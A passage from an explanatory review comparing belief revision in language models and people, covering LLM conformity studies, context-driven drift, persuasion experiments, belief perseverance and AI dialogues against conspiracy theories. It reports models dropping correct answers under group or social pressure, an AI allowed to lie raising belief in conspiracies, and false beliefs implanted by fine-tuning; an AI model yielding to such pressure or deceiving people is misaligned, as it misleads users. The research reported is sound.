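Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted the experiment for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took questions that each model had answered correctly alone and showed it the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models followed the group 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% when they reasoned in writing first. One small Llama model followed the group 40.8% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

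So most of these models gave in less often than Asch's participants. The comparison is rough, because Asch's participants had to contradict a room full of people aloud, while a model only received seven letters in a prompt.

The models also made poor use of a participant who disagreed with the majority. Soffer and colleagues told them that they and the other participants belonged to groups, some of them meaningless, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, the model followed it 16.7% of the time. Adding one member of that group who gave the right answer barely changed this, and adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. Group membership affects people much more. In a 1990 experiment that the paper describes, people followed a wrong majority 58% of the time if it came from their own group and 8% if it came from another.

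The newest models still conform to a group's answer, but only if they find it plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill in the missing word in a sentence 100 times to see which words it chose by itself. Then they offered it the word it had chosen most often and one it had chosen less often, and told it that ten other participants had all chosen the less frequent one.

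If the second word was one that the model sometimes chose on its own, its share of the answers rose by an average of 49 percentage points. If the model had never chosen the word but it was close in meaning to the favourite, its share rose by 30 points. The share did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. Several words can be right in such a sentence, so following the group is hardly wrong, and people also give more weight to others' opinions when they are unsure. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone might move a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, though it resembles how the newer models in the core-beliefs study went from conceding a point about knowledge to withdrawing a fact.

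### Drift without an argument

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something else to do, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which their actions implied a position, such as choosing a restaurant when one of the options is vegan.

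Some of the tasks involved persuasion. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and potentially harmful requests, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Their actions changed about equally often, in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude, so Claude's actions changed more often than its stated position. When one model set out to persuade the other, most changes in stated position came early, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

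In the other tasks, the models only read. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions, generally towards the politics of the text. The other five models changed theirs on 7% to 18%. When the models researched on the web themselves, which left shorter extracts in the context window, they changed their positions on 2% to 11% of questions.

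Geng and colleagues then removed up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. This did not consistently reduce the changes, which suggests that the models were responding to the general slant of the text rather than to particular facts or arguments.

These percentages are not error rates, because the questions had no agreed answers and the debates used questions on which the models disagreed from the start. Some of the change is probably noise, since Gemma sometimes changed its answer about a city when it had received no advice and its earlier answer was hidden.

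### The same arguments, put to people and models

The most direct comparison uses arguments that people had already judged. On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers told eight models to play the poster, showed them one reply at a time, and asked whether it had changed their view.

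They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Exactly half of these replies had persuaded the poster, so chance agreement is 50% regardless of how many replies a model labels persuasive. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the poster's verdict on 58.9% of the replies, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, matched about 54%, for a kappa of 0.079.

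Three of the models were too resistant, four (including GPT-5.5) were too receptive, and one was balanced. The table shows how often three of the models accepted each kind of reply, calculated from their error rates. In the last row, the model predicts as an outside observer whether the poster would change her mind, instead of playing the poster.

| Model | Accepted replies that had persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that had failed |
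|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as the poster | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% |

Gemini looks extremely easy to persuade in one role and extremely hard to persuade in the other, although the posts and replies were the same. The wording of the task had a large effect on how easily the models were persuaded, and all eight were more resistant as observers. None of them was good at identifying the replies that had persuaded people. In every row, the model accepted those replies only a little more often than the unpersuasive ones.

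Longer replies and replies with links did better with both models and people. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while replies that stayed close to the post's wording did better with models. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies.

An important limit of the study is that the models never held the opinions they were defending. They were guessing or acting out a stranger's reaction, and Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments with historical characters show that a model can play a part without adopting its beliefs. Another person guessing the posters' reactions might not have done much better. Some posters may have changed their minds without awarding a delta, or done so later in the discussion, and whether an argument works depends on things about the poster that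 aren't in the post.

### Easier to persuade, or less consistent?

These experiments do not support a general claim that models are easier to persuade than people. Most open models went along with a group's wrong answer less often than Asch's participants did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, human persuaders changed people's answers about half the time, which is within the range that Huang, Kwak and An found for models. The strongest evidence that models are easily persuaded is that they abandoned facts such as 2 + 2 = 4, which few people would seriously doubt after a conversation. However, nobody has tried the same script on people, and newer models resisted more.

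The evidence that models are inconsistent is much stronger. The same model may keep or drop an answer depending on whether it is shown that the answer was its own, whether the user mentions an expert, or whether it is given the role of participant or observer. People are inconsistent too, but a person brings the same memories and commitments to each conversation, and her friends will notice if she keeps changing her mind. A user who wins an argument with a chatbot may have found only one of many wordings that produce the answer she wanted, and she will have to repeat the argument in the next conversation.

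## Laboratory experiments on how people keep and revise beliefs

In early experiments on how people change their minds, psychologists gave participants evidence, sometimes retracted it, and compared what participants then believed with what they should have believed. Other researchers have since repeated many of these experiments, and their results suggest that people are less stubborn than they seemed in the early studies.

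### Twelve poker chips

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues used bags of poker chips to compare people's judgments with Bayes' rule. In one version, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other contains 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

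A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from that bag as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones:

odds after = 1 × (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30

When the evidence supported odds of 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%, people typically estimated between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this tendency to revise beliefs too little "conservatism". In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, he estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as a single one should.

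Someone who answers 75% has given odds of only 3 to 1. One extra red chip would justify odds of 7 to 3, so she has treated four extra red chips as if they were about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, she has moved 32% of the way to the right answer. The small pretrained models that Imran and colleagues tested typically moved 30% to 48% of the way, but the tasks were too different for the similarity to mean much.

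Edwards thought that people understood what each chip meant but were bad at adding the chips up. The size of the error also depends on how informative each chip is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people were less conservative when each chip told them less. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tried much weaker evidence than earlier researchers had. They gave 500 people single clues of 16 different strengths and found that people react too much to the weakest ones. Their results fit the formula

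perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that the clue justifies. If a clue should make someone 51% sure, the formula predicts that she will be 52% sure, as though the clue were almost twice as strong. A clue that justifies 90% leaves her only 83% sure. The errors change direction at about 64%, and almost all earlier experiments had used stronger clues than that, which explains why conservatism looked universal.

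If the formula also holds for a clue as strong as all 12 chips together, a person given that single clue would be about 90% sure. Misjudging the clue's strength would then explain the fall from 97% to 90%, and failing to add up the chips would explain the further fall to 75%. This supports Edwards's explanation. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people didn't respond enough to the number of clues they received.

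People also make some of these errors when they have money at stake. In more than 5 million transactions on a sports-betting market, prices moved too much early in a match, when news is weak evidence about the result, and too little near the end.

In a 2022 study by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, people underreacted to strong evidence and underreacted even more when an experimenter retracted it, according to Augenblick and colleagues.

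### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

It is easy to say how a rational person should respond to a retraction. If she believed something only because of certain evidence and then learns that the evidence was invented, she should go back to what she thought before.

Belief perseverance is when a belief survives after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested for it in 204 female high-school and university students. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. In a debriefing afterwards, the experimenters explained that they had chosen the scores at random before the students began. The students understood this, but those given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores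 did. Students who had only watched also rated the high scorers as more able.

The students in that study had beliefs about themselves, which they might have had reasons to protect. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) chose a question that hardly anyone cares about, whether people who like taking risks make good firefighters. Each student read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. For half the students, the successful one had given riskier answers on a test, and for the other half he had given more cautious ones. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters then told most of the students that they had made up both firefighters and did not know how risk-taking was really related to success at the job.

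Finally, the students predicted how good and bad firefighters would answer five new questions. Each score below is the percentage of risky answers they predicted for good firefighters minus the percentage they predicted for bad ones. The scores come from the second of two experiments.

| Group | Read that risk-takers do better | Read that cautious people do better | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
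| Debriefing, no written explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Debriefing after a written explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Debriefing removed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth among those who had. Each figure comes from just ten students, and writing the explanation may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing as well as protecting it afterwards. The experimenters ruled out the possibility that the students had misunderstood or disbelieved the debriefing, since all of them could describe it correctly and none expressed suspicion. One student who had read the first version worried about those who had read the other version, because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

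Some of this persistence may be reasonable. A student who has thought about firefighters running into burning buildings has found an argument for risk-taking that doesn't depend on the invented cases. But students who had read the opposite cases found arguments for caution just as easily, and Anderson and colleagues point out that the two groups can't both have moved closer to the truth. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have dropped the belief once its recorded reasons were removed, but the students had added reasons of their own, which the debriefing did not address.

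A fuller debriefing can work much better. Ross and colleagues also tried one that explained belief perseverance itself, and it generally removed the students' false beliefs about their own ability. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a short video of a theft and then asked misleading questions, such as one that mentioned a woman's "red jacket" when the jacket was grey. When they tested people about a week after an ordinary debriefing, some still gave the false details. In a second study, with 439 people, a debriefing that named each false detail eliminated the effect. To change their minds, people in these experiments needed to hear exactly which belief was wrong and how they had come to hold it.

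### The warehouse fire

People can also accept a correction, remember it, and still reason as if they had never heard it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the best-known demonstration, from 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Another group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first was more likely to use the paint and gas to explain what had happened.

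Researchers usually measure such an effect with d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Johnson and Seifert's effect was very large (d = 1.52). In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who answered six questions about the fire by dividing ten points among four possible answers to each. People who had read about the paint gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted it, and the others gave 15.8. The effect was d = 0.69, less than half the original, and with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

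An earlier study by Connor Desai and Reimers, in 2019, found no difference between its groups. The comparison group was told that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, so both groups had read about the paint. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this study made people read more slowly and so absorb the correction better. But mentioning a plausible cause may also be enough to influence people's answers, whether or not they ever believed it. Laurent and colleagues' own experiment can't rule this out, because its comparison group never read about paint.

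The effect is also much smaller in the literature as a whole. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies of 6,527 people. They found that corrections don't completely remove the influence of false information, but the remaining effect was small (r = −0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1). More of the influence remained when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from the original source of the mistake.

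*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments, which found mixed evidence that a retracted claim, such as that a man called John had an affair with his best friend's wife, still affected what people thought of him. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that giving people a detailed warning beforehand that retracted information could still influence them reduced this effect but did not prevent it completely.

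A correction works best when it supplies another cause. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the paint when the correction also gave a different explanation for the fire, such as arson. If people learn only that the closet was empty, the story no longer makes sense.

The continued influence effect is the closest human parallel to the missing ripple effects in edited models. In both cases, the direct answer changes but some conclusions still depend on the old fact. But after a typical correction, people's inferences are on average almost the same as if they had never encountered the false claim, while edited models often miss most of the consequences of a new fact. This comparison is rough because explaining a fire is easier than following a chain of facts about a prime minister's wife.

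### An average that hid the effect

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined results from a different group of studies, covering 75 reports, and concluded that corrections of scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not significantly different from zero).

They calculated this figure by combining two measurements. The drop in belief in a false claim after a correction counted as positive. The belief that remained, compared with that of people who had never heard the claim or of the same people before they heard it, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds someone lost on a diet with the five she still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect. When he separated the measurements, corrections reduced belief by d = 0.48, and the remaining belief was 0.39. Butler, DeGutis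 and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) reply that they never claimed corrections have no effect. They wanted to know whether a correction outweighs the misinformation that survives it, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both the correction's effect and the surviving misinformation. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence leave out cases where little misinformation persisted. Combining the two measures made these biases partly cancel out. Their own estimate of the reduction in belief is 0.39.

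Both sides therefore agree that corrections reduce belief in false scientific claims but don't eliminate it. Judging by the figures, people seem to move roughly halfway back, but this estimate is rough because the two measurements come mostly from different experiments. Simmons also warns readers not to rely on such averages, including his own.

Most laboratory experiments also test beliefs that are easy to correct. People read an invented story about strangers, believe part of it for a few minutes, and then read that this part was wrong. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found that real-world misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation made up for an experiment, and that misinformation about politics and marketing is harder to correct than misinformation about health. The effects of corrections can also fade, though *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*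 (2026) reports that simple reminders made them last significantly longer. A fair comparison with beliefs a model acquired during pretraining would need to test beliefs that people have held for years.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For about a decade, many people thought that correcting a political belief could strengthen it. The evidence for this "backfire effect" came mainly from experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. They had students read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions added a correction saying that investigators had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. About a third of the conservatives who read the article without the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with nearly two thirds of the conservatives who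 read the correction. A second experiment did not reproduce this result for Iraq but found a similar one for a claim about tax cuts.

The groups of conservatives in these experiments were small. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published a much larger test, with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, chosen to include those on which people should be most likely to resist correction. They found no backfire on any issue. On average, people of every political leaning moved towards the facts. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on experiments that corrected false claims by Donald Trump. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him stayed the same. In 2021, Nyhan wrote that the backfire effect cannot explain why political misperceptions last so long.

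A second version of the theory held that a correction might backfire by repeating the false claim and making it more familiar. Repetition does make statements seem truer, but *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) reports that later studies failed to reproduce this backfire effect either.

Some apparent backfires are probably noise. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reported in 2022 that apparent backfires were more common on questions people answered less consistently from one occasion to the next. Noise may also explain some of the 38% of people in Dalege and van der Does's survey who moved away from the scientific view.

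Political beliefs are still not easy to correct. The meta-analysis *Fact-Checking* (2020) found that fact-checks improve political beliefs by d = 0.29 on average, and by substantially less when they conflict with people's existing beliefs and ideology. People resist corrections by changing their beliefs too little, and they often keep the attitudes that a false belief seemed to support. The result with Trump's supporters resembles the result with models fine-tuned on documents about factory farming, which changed their answers to direct questions but not their behaviour in other tasks.

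### Old intuitions in educated minds

Schooling is perhaps the most thorough way societies change beliefs. A child may think that the Sun goes round the Earth or that only things that move are alive, and years of lessons teach the child better ideas. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether the old ideas disappear.

Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 150 university students to judge 200 scientific statements as true or false, as quickly as possible. Intuition and science agree on some of these statements, such as that the Moon revolves around the Earth, and disagree on others, such as that the Earth revolves around the Sun. Across ten subjects, from astronomy to genetics, the students were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed. The researchers concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions but does not replace them.

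Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington found the same pattern in 2016 in older adults and professional scientists. Other researchers have found it with different tests. In 2009, Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill reported that even biology professors took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues found in 2013 that physical scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more false explanations that give nature a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

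A delay is indirect evidence that an old belief is competing with the new one. Statements that contradict intuition may be less familiar, or people may have learned them later, and either could slow an answer without such competition. But the errors people make under time pressure are harder to explain this way, because they tend to match the intuition.

A biologist can teach evolution for 30 years and still have childhood intuitions, so it would be unfair to call a model's correction a failure only because a trace of the old answer remains. But the old answer can return more easily in a model. The biologist gives the right answer when she has a moment to think, whereas a few steps of training on related text can make a model produce knowledge that its owner had tried to erase.

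### Lost in the mall

Researchers have also implanted beliefs in people, which can be compared directly with synthetic document fine-tuning. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of them, but the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall and being rescued by an elderly stranger, was false. By the final interview, six people (25%) said they remembered the false event at least partly.

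Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people, and their coders judged that 35% had a false memory. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin examined the data and objected to this way of counting. They argued that many of these people recalled only fragments of the suggested story, and that some may have been describing a real occasion when they were lost.

The number of participants who had a false memory depends heavily on the definition of one. *Unringing the bell* reports that only 13.8% of the people in the replication said they remembered the event, but 52% believed it had happened. The definition matters a great deal to a court deciding whether a witness could have a false memory of abuse. For the question of changing beliefs, the 52% is the most relevant figure, though it depends entirely on what people said about themselves.

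Most of these beliefs disappeared once the researchers told people the truth. Immediately after the debriefing, 6.8% still believed the story, and three days later 8% did. The memories faded more slowly, to 11% and then 6%. In an earlier study that Greenspan and Loftus describe, researchers persuaded people that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. After the debriefing, 38% of those who had formed a false memory still had it but no longer believed it. One of them accepted his father's word that there had been no ride, then added, "But I really still have images of the balloon". *Debriefing works* also found that a week after people learned that invented news stories were false, they no longer believed most of the false memories they still had.

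Debriefing did much less in the firefighter experiment. This is probably because people in the mall experiment learned that the event was made up, while the firefighter debriefing only removed the evidence and left the question open.

This sort of false belief is easier to implant in a model than in a person, but harder to remove by talking alone. Implanting the mall story took a cooperative relative, a questionnaire and two interviews for each person, and it convinced only about half of them. Slocum and colleagues implanted most of their plausible claims in a model with documents that cost about $80 to write, and every copy of that model would hold the new belief. But a short explanation removed the belief from most people, whereas the model usually kept its belief when told that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false. The people did have better reason to accept the correction,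 because it came from the experimenters who had made up the story, while the model had only an unsupported statement in its prompt.

### Why people resist, and whether networks could

One explanation for the continued influence effect is that a correction doesn't delete the original claim, so the two compete in memory. The claim may come to mind automatically, while recalling the correction may take effort. This fits the finding that corrections work less well against claims people have heard many times. It would also explain why intuitions slow scientists down.

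This competition has a clear counterpart in networks. Edited and retrained models often keep old knowledge in their weights, and it can come back after further training. But old knowledge doesn't explain every failure after a correction, since the models that Tian and Rizoiu corrected did not go back to the false capitals.

Another explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened and don't fully revise it when part of it turns out to be false. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this on 435 people, who read a news report that gave a cause for the shutdown of a waterworks and then retracted it. The cause and the retraction each came from either a journalist or a blogger with little credibility. The researchers asked people how they understood the events after each statement, and later measured how far they still agreed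 with the retracted statement.

Credible sources had more influence, but only when people knew the source before they read the statement. When they did, their understanding of the events after the retraction accounted for all of the effect of the first source's credibility and part of the effect of the second's. If people had only failed to recall the retraction, learning about the sources afterwards should still have helped them judge which statement to trust. Hey and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem arises mainly when people take in the retraction, though they acknowledge that their theory can't explain some results.

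Models have only a partial counterpart to this. A model that reads the whole story in its prompt also has to make sense of a fire with no known cause, and might well still blame the paint. In training, however, nothing in a gradient step detects that a correction has left an event unexplained. Sources also affect people and models differently. The people in Hey and colleagues' experiment discounted a blogger they knew about in advance, while Slocum and colleagues' models still learned most of the false claims from documents that opened with a warning.

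People may also resist because they want a belief to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The classic evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. In a common design, people write an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion then shifts towards the essay, supposedly because they need to justify having chosen to write it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test of this design with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. People's opinions did shift towards their essays, but the shift was no larger among those who felt free to refuse than among those who didn't, so the need to justify a choice may not be the cause.

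The firefighter experiment also shows that people can keep a belief without a strong motive, since the students had no stake in the answer. A belief may be even harder to change when it is part of someone's identity. Gersema's *Which brain networks respond when someone sticks to a belief?* describes an experiment in which 40 American liberals read five objections to each of 16 statements they agreed with. Their belief in non-political statements, such as that Edison invented the light bulb, fell by one or two points on a seven-point scale, but their political beliefs hardly changed. The people who resisted most had more activity in brain areas involved in emotion and the perception of threat. Identity may not be the only reason for the difference, though, because the political statements were mostly about what the law or the government should do. A fact about an earlier lamp can count directly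 against the claim about Edison, whereas no single fact settles whether gun laws should be stricter.

Feelings can also outlast the beliefs that caused them. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught people that certain Chinese characters had pleasant or unpleasant meanings, then told them the meanings were wrong. The participants still preferred the characters they had linked with pleasant words.

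A person's friends often share her political beliefs and give her a reason to keep them. Nothing comparable protects a fact in a network's weights from a gradient step. The closest parallel in conversation is Gemma's tendency to keep its earlier answer when that answer was visible to it. Friendship can even have the opposite effect on a model, as in Sokol and colleagues' study, where some models gave up their correct answer about the capital of Spain because a user said they were friends.

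## Trials that try to change people's minds

People in laboratory experiments often revise something they learned only minutes earlier, whereas campaigners and, more recently, chatbots try to change views people have held for years. Researchers test whether they succeed by choosing at random who gets the message, then asking everyone the same questions.

The effects below are in points out of 100. For votes, one point means one extra vote for every 100 people contacted. For ratings, it means the average answer moved by a hundredth of the scale, because either a few people changed their minds completely or many changed them slightly.

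### Campaigns before an election

American elections provide the best evidence that people hardly change. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, real campaigns contacted voters by post, by phone, through advertisements or at the door. In the last two months before a general election, the best estimate of the effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence was one in 175.

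Talking to voters in person or by phone did little better, with an average effect of 0.58 points and a plausible range from −0.50 to 1.66. Most of this evidence comes from Kalla and Broockman's own experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The canvassers tried to persuade some voters to support a candidate and gave others an unrelated message.

The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so poor canvassing doesn't explain these results. Campaigns on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a law, had an average effect of 3.2 points. In primaries and ballot measures, voters can't simply pick their party's candidate. Kalla and Broockman argue that in a general election most voters follow their party and have already heard the arguments a canvasser could offer.

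In late August 2016, canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points. By election day, the effect on those voters had disappeared. The same canvassing had no effect when it was done closer to the election.

These results are weaker evidence of stubborn beliefs than they look. A vote only records which candidate someone prefers, so a voter who goes from 90% to 70% sure of her choice counts as unchanged. She may also accept what a canvasser tells her about a candidate and still prefer that candidate's party, as Trump's supporters did when they accepted corrections of his claims. And if she has already heard an argument ten times, hearing it again should change her beliefs very little under Bayes' rule.

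Some voters were easier to persuade, but the campaign had to run experiments to find them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, using early experiments to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition. They treat such exceptions as tentative.

### Ten minutes at the door

A different kind of conversation had a much larger effect. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested deep canvassing, which asks people to think about their own experience. Canvassers from a gay and transgender rights campaign in Miami asked voters for their views on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to connect it with what transgender people go through.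 The conversation took about ten minutes.

In all, 501 voters came to the door. Canvassers had this conversation with some of them and talked to the others about recycling. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over three months. They presented the surveys as general opinion research and included dozens of unrelated questions so that voters would not connect the surveys with the canvassers.

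The conversation raised people's warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect was still clear after three months. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

Support for the law did not differ between the groups in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many people didn't know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the third survey, six weeks after the visit. On a scale from −3 to +3, support was then 0.36 higher among those who had had the conversation, or 6% of the scale's range.

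To test whether the effect would withstand opposing arguments, the researchers also showed everyone an advertisement from a campaign against such a law. Support fell in both groups, but the groups still differed by 6.7 points. At three months, support had recovered in both groups and the difference was 5 points. The estimates for the law are less certain than those for warmth, because several of them were only just statistically significant.

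Democrats and Republicans both became more accepting, as did people whose initial support was above average and those whose support was below it. This fits the political scientist Alexander Coppock's argument that different groups usually respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar small amounts. If he is right, hearing the case for a view rarely makes its opponents more opposed, which is also consistent with the failure to reproduce the backfire effect.

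The people in this trial were unusually willing to take part. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters, and only 1,825 completed the first survey. The conversation also aimed to change a feeling, and nobody had to accept that a factual belief was wrong.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they involve factual claims and believers have often heard the objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. People in a control group talked to the model about something else.

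Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. Someone who rated it 80 out of 100 would end up at about 64. That is a large change for a short conversation, but it still leaves her closer to believing the theory than rejecting it. The effect also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and it was still present two months later in the one experiment with a follow-up. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

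The journal *Science* has since warned readers about problems with the data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error added extra rows to the published file. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and left the effect at about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, whose early work had suggested the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

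Later experiments tried to identify what makes these conversations work. *Just the facts* tested eight versions with 1,297 people, and most variations made little difference. But the effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the effect held whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

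Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations tailored to a person's values worked about as well as those tailored to the information behind the person's claim. Both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. People with the strongest beliefs changed most, though their beliefs also had the most room to weaken.

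Many people who seem immune to evidence may never have heard a good answer to their own reasons. A general fact-check can't address each reader's reasons, which may be why its effects are smaller. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that found modest reductions in conspiracy belief from fact-checking and from offering another explanation. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also reduce belief in emerging theories, before people become attached to them.

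But the same method also works for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. Truth had some advantages: arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments.

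The experiment gives people a test similar to those that language models do badly on. Bajaj and Tiganj found that models followed mistaken experts, and people in this experiment followed invented evidence. Neither the models nor the people could check what they were told. Telling the persuading model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

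### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies tested ordinary political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. They rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

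Hackenburg and colleagues then compared ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5, compared with reading a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different training after pretraining | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
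| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
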